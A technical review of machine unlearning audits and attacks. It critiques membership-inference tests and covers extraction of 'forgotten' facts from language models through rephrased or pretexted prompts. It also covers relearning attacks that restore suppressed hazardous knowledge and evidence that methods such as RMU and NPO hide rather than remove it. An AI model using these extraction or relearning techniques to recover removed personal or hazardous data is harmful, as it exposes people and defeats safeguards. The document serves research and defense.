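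The main formula also assumes δ = 0, whereas certificates based on Gaussian noise have a positive δ. With thousands of guesses, even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the paper's extended formula useless. A simpler comparison with a reference network that used none of the candidates avoids this problem, though the paper does not make it. Guesses based on that network would match the random split only by chance, which would almost never produce 1,900 correct guesses out of 3,000. A certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would therefore allow such a score in at most about one run in 100,000. Guesses against the ascent method averaged nearly 2,000 correct, so allowing a small positive δ would not make a claim of strong unlearning plausible for that method.

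Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to a more basic assumption in many audits, that deleted examples resemble either training examples or unused ones. An attacker usually learns to separate these two groups, and the audit counts a deleted example as forgotten if the attacker places it with the unused ones. But deleted examples may resemble neither group. If unlearning makes a network unusually bad at recognizing someone's photograph, an attacker looking for high confidence will miss the photograph, even though the abnormal error reveals that it was in the training data.

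Sun and colleagues claim to prove that this mismatch makes such audits too optimistic. Their theorem only adds a term for the mismatch to an upper limit on the attacker's error, and an upper limit does not prove that the error occurs. But the practical warning is sound. It applies less to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, who fitted their curves to examples that had actually gone through unlearning.

A stronger attack can also find what an earlier one missed. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents the Reminiscence Attack, in which the attacker trains the unlearned network a little further before testing it. To test whether a network has unlearned a whole class, the attacker trains it on that class and counts the steps until it reaches high accuracy. A network tends to relearn an old class faster than it learns a new one.

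For single examples, the attacker fine-tunes the network on retained data, or on examples that look like it, and then runs the likelihood-ratio attack. If unlearning was incomplete, this training improves the network's accuracy more on deleted examples than on new ones. Xiao and colleagues report gains over earlier attacks that are large in the best case for whole classes and much smaller for single examples. The single-example version needs access to the weights; without it, the attacker can only run the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack.

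A valid certificate already covers an attack that trains the released network further, because that training is only another computation on the network. Heuristic methods have no such protection, so a clean audit is little evidence that they resist attacks the auditor did not try.

### Comparing the networks before and after deletion

An observer who kept the original network falls outside the guarantee, even after exact retraining, because that copy did use the forget set.

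Comparing the outputs of the original and retrained networks can suggest which examples were deleted. If confidence in a photograph falls from 99% in the original network to 60% in the retrained one, the drop suggests that the photograph was deleted, because a retained photograph would probably score high in both networks and an unused one lower in both. Bertran and colleagues used this kind of comparison to reconstruct deleted records from linear models. Fu and colleagues later applied it to deep networks, training a classifier on the differences and sums of the two networks' predicted probabilities to sort examples into deleted, retained and unused. The attack needs only the networks' outputs and a separate dataset for training.

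Fu and colleagues tested the attack on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with sharded training as the unlearning method. Although sharded training removes data exactly, the attack correctly sorted 95.6% of examples into retained, deleted and unused, compared with about a third for random guessing. Hayes and colleagues had tried a similar three-way test. According to Fu and colleagues, Hayes's group could easily pick out retained examples but could not separate deleted from unused ones by the unlearned network's outputs alone.

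Withholding the original network prevents the comparison, unless someone has saved a copy of it or its outputs. Fu and colleagues tried differentially private training, hiding the predicted probabilities, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best balance between protection and accuracy.

Deletion can also expose people who did not ask for it. Fu and colleagues ran an older membership attack before and after full retraining. The share of retained examples that it correctly flagged as training data rose from 80% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 83% on TinyImageNet. Without the matching false-positive rates, these true-positive rates do not show how much the attack improved overall, because an attack that flagged all examples more often would also score higher.

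A plausible cause is what researchers call the privacy onion effect. When a developer removes the most exposed outliers, examples that used to be safe can become the new outliers. A certificate does not protect against this, because it requires the network to resemble a retrained one, which may also expose the retained data.

### Whether perturbed images break a certificate

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Unseen Threat* that a certified network can still reveal deleted images when someone alters them slightly. They call this residual knowledge. For each deleted image, they create 100 copies with slight random noise, then divide the share that the unlearned network labels correctly by the share that a retrained network labels correctly. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned network correctly labels more of the copies than the retrained one.

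One CIFAR-10 experiment used noisy gradient descent to delete 2,000 airplane images from a ResNet-18. When the noise added to the images had a standard deviation of about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about 7% of the deleted images had a ratio above 1. Overall, however, the unlearned network was much worse than the retrained network at recognizing the noisy copies, recognizing only 9% of them compared with 73%.

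Some images would probably have a ratio above 1 even if unlearning were perfect, because two networks retrained with different random choices disagree on some images. Hsu and colleagues do not measure this variation. They compare the retrained network with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Without a second retrained network, they cannot tell how much of the 7% comes from residual memorization and how much from randomness.

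Their results on a much smaller dataset are more troubling. An unlearning method based on a linear approximation of the network left 48 of 100 deleted images with a ratio above 1. The unlearned network recognized noisy copies 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the retrained network.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the claim that disagreement is "inevitable". It assigns the troublesome cases a probability of about

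2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)),

which is 0.003% at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Even this is too high as a prediction. The underlying lemma proves that the probability is at most this large, but the propositions treat it as the probability itself. Exact retraining is a counterexample: it satisfies any certificate with positive ε and δ, yet the two distributions are identical, so the troublesome cases never arise.

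Hsu and colleagues also confuse identical distributions with identical networks. They state that a network unlearned with ε = δ = 0 cannot disagree with a retrained one, but even two independent retraining runs can disagree with each other. A certificate limits what an attacker can infer about the forget set from any test, including one with perturbed images, but it does not guarantee that two particular networks will give the same answers.

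The experiments by Hsu and colleagues also do not test a certificate. They list four of their methods as having certified guarantees in principle: Guo and colleagues' certified removal, noisy gradient descent, a method that scales noise by the curvature of the loss, and the linear approximation. They report no ε or δ for any of them. Certified removal updated only the last layer of its network, and noisy gradient descent started from a network trained without noise and ran for two epochs on CIFAR-10.

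RURK, the proposed remedy, fine-tunes the network to make it worse at recognizing altered copies of deleted images. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, the resulting network mislabeled 62% of the copies, compared with 27% for the retrained network. This lowers the ratio, but unusually poor recognition, like unusually good recognition, can identify a deleted image.

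## Removing personal data and hazardous knowledge from language models

Developers use unlearning on language models for two purposes. One is to delete particular records of someone's personal data on request. The other is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as expertise that could help someone build a biological weapon. Hazardous knowledge is a capability that developers can't define by listing records.

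A certificate suits the removal of personal data in principle, because it is defined for a forget set, the specific training data to be removed. The provider still has to find all the relevant text. If a woman asks a company to delete her home address and the address appears on 40 web pages in the training data, a perfect certificate for one page still lets the model learn the address from the other 39.

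Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify than personal data. A model can learn laboratory technique from thousands of papers and textbooks, most of them harmless on their own. If a developer deletes the 1,000 most alarming papers and retrains from scratch, the removal is exact (ε = 0) and the certificate is valid, but the model may still piece together the same hazardous answers from the remaining text.

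Few developers could afford that retraining anyway. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. Sharded training doesn't help if the model was originally trained without it. The noise required for a strong certificate would overwhelm a model of that size, and methods that use only the forget set cannot generally match retraining. Unlearning for language models is therefore almost always heuristic, and developers have to rely on tests.

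### What the right to erasure asks of a model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data on several grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. It does not specify how the right applies to a trained model's parameters. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, partly addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge each case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining people's personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant.

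The Board's test differs from a comparison with retraining. A model retrained without a man's blog may still output his employer's name because a newspaper article in the retain set mentions it. The model could then fail the Board's test even though the blog was deleted exactly.

In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad see a similar mismatch. Legislators wrote privacy law with databases in mind, where deleting a record removes it. The law is meant to give people control over their information, but a model can match a retrained one and still contain patterns that influence what it generates about a person or help someone identify them.

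Hutson and colleagues recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because it gives the provider a record to show an auditor. For everyday use, they recommend cheaper output filters. They want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, up to ordering a company to delete the whole model. Language model providers cannot yet follow the advice on certified unlearning, because strong certificates so far cover only much smaller networks.

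### High scores and leaked answers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether heuristic unlearning methods stop a model from revealing personal facts. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model with downloadable weights, on the TOFU benchmark. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The team then used six methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

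Two of the methods steer the model through its prompt without changing its weights, and their forgetting scores fell almost to zero as the forget set grew. The other four change the weights. NPO makes the forget-set answers less probable than they were in the original model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU, originally a method for removing hazardous knowledge, disrupts the model's internal processing of the forget set.

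The standard score, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with one trained without data about the forgotten authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test on the probabilities the two models assign to right and wrong answers, so a score near 1 means the test found almost no difference.

Gupta and colleagues then asked the 40 questions about the two authors in the 1% forget set, each in eight styles. Some styles rephrased the question and others added a pretext for answering it. They used a second language model to revise failed attempts and a third to judge whether each reply revealed the reference answer.

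| Method | Forget Quality | Replies judged to leak |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

By the standard score, the model unlearned with SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from one that had never seen the authors, but three-quarters of its replies counted as leaks. Even the prompt style closest to a plain question produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Much of the discrepancy therefore probably comes from the score, which does not measure what a model writes.

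The leak rates may be overestimates, however. The judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A human reviewer agreed with seven of ten decisions. In one disputed case, the judge gave a reply 0.739 even though the model had invented the professions of an author's parents.

Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example of a leak, the model says that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues do not report a leak rate for a model that was never trained on the authors, so it is unclear how much of the 73% to 84% comes from memory. Some replies almost certainly do, including one that correctly stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt and another that reproduced a long reference answer word for word.

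Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. The researchers scored these answers by their overlap with the wording of the reference answer, which can miss a correct answer in another language. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Gupta and colleagues' summary of the study for Microsoft's research blog, describes a gap between appearing to forget information and making it hard to recover. The evidence supports that conclusion, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

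### Evidence for the person who asked

People who request deletion usually cannot check whether it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers measure how far the probability of each answer fell between the original model and the unlearned one:

G = average over the words of the answer of (log p_original − log p_unlearned).

If unlearning cuts the probability of every word from 50% to 5%, G is about 2.3. The provider has evidence of deletion if G is reliably higher for the records it was asked to delete than for the records it retained.

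Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on TOFU against this criterion and three others: forgetting the requested data, retaining everything else, and giving outsiders no sign of which records are gone. No method met all four. Ten made the model lose too much of what it should have retained, and for three of those, including NPO, this was the only failure. The eleventh, DPO, retained enough but made the deleted records identifiable. The criteria conflict, because a large change in the answers about a person is good evidence of deletion but can look odd to an outsider.

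A high G shows that the model's answers changed, but the model may still contain the information. The user also has to trust the provider's figures, because only the provider has both models.

Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that leave too little evidence. They train the model further until G for the requested answers approaches 6, which is about a 400-fold drop in the typical probability of each word. The original model then drafts every reply, and a filter rejects drafts with a high G. Average results improved on all four criteria, but the model that learned the person's data remains in use behind the filter, which is difficult to reconcile with a right to erasure.

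### How models hide hazardous knowledge

In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, a widely used benchmark for hazardous knowledge, along with the unlearning method RMU. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover background knowledge related to weapons or attacks but harmless in itself, so the score measures danger only indirectly. The benchmark also comes with texts to use as a forget set.

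RMU changes the vector of numbers, h, that one of the network's layers produces for each word. It minimizes

‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h_old‖² on ordinary text.

The first term pushes h toward a fixed random direction u, and c sets how far. The second term keeps h close to its original value, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The later layers then receive scrambled input on hazardous topics, so the model's answers on those topics get worse.

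A WMDP score, whether low or high, does not prove whether a model has the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The following figures are from an article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter. When Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they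 could answer before unlearning.

Some unlearning methods made cybersecurity text act as a trigger that disrupts the model's processing. With others, including NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the output. A few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons could account for the suppression of some answers.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that this kind of hiding can be almost complete. A language model's last step turns a hidden vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hidden vector can therefore hold information along a direction that changes all the scores almost equally, with little effect on the output.

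Let κ be the largest deviation from an equal shift, and let μ be the average position along that direction for each possible value of a secret. The output then carries at most κ² × Var(μ) of information about the secret. The hidden vector carries at least

½ log(1 + N/τ²),

where τ² is the variance of the noise along the direction and N measures the spread of μ. (N equals the variance if μ follows a normal distribution.) With a normal μ of variance 3, τ² = 1 and κ = 0.01, the hidden vector holds at least one bit about the secret, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. The output reveals less than a thousandth of a bit.

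The theorem shows that outputs and hidden vectors can differ this much, but not that they do in any particular model. To check, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders to read answers from the hidden layers of unlearned models. In one example, a model treated with NPO gave the wrong year for an event in a news story, but the decoder for one of its later layers gave the correct year.

### What returns after further training

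A relearning test trains an unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Training on the removed text could simply teach it again, so in 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger split the supposedly removed facts into two groups, neither of which could be deduced from the other. They trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. 新智元 reports that accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The training included none of those facts, so the model had probably retained them.

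Reisizadeh and colleagues tested relearning on news articles by training unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Much of the removed information returned with every existing method they tested. Their own method, PARS, trains the network to defeat decoders attached to several layers at once. After relearning, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the original wording than a model treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, but it retained only 19% less knowledge of the content.

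### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training, so there was nothing to unlearn. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). A first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology keywords. The strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless in the last phase of training, where it discarded about 5%. The full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation required.

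To limit guessing, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test where the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored near chance on that test and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They report that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards. Their test is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because the training text contains the missing knowledge, so even a model that never had it would eventually learn it.

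Filtering amounts to choosing a forget set by topic and training without it. The results suggest that the remaining text did not teach these models the missing facts, but are weak evidence about more capable models, which may infer more from what remains. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public biology benchmark, barely more than always choosing the longest answer would score.

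Filtered models can also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing much as RMU does, reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. No defense withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

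A developer who already has a trained model could use distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues proposed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Knowledge that remains in the old network's hidden layers but never affects its outputs cannot pass to the new one. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered models with at most 500 million parameters and 500 steps of hostile training, so the evidence is more limited than for filtering. Distillation also requires training another network, which uses much of the computation that unlearning is meant to save.

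### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Suppressing outputs may be enough for a hosted model, because users can query it but cannot inspect its hidden layers or train it further. The provider can also filter questions and replies and block people who keep trying to extract the information. For hazardous knowledge, making useful answers rarer and harder to get lowers the risk even if the model still gives some. Guo and colleagues accepted that some applications may need a less restrictive notion of removal than theirs.

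Removing personal data leaves less room for error, because a single successful question can expose someone. Gupta and colleagues produced their leaks using only queries, so a provider that relies on these methods also needs effective filters. That arrangement might satisfy a person who mainly wants a chatbot to stop repeating an old address, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the company to stop holding the address in any form.

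The case for suppression is much weaker when anyone can download the weights. Users can remove the provider's filters and retrain the model, and the provider cannot recall the copies. Suppression can also fail without an attack. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data gained no hazardous knowledge. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore restore hazardous knowledge without intending to.
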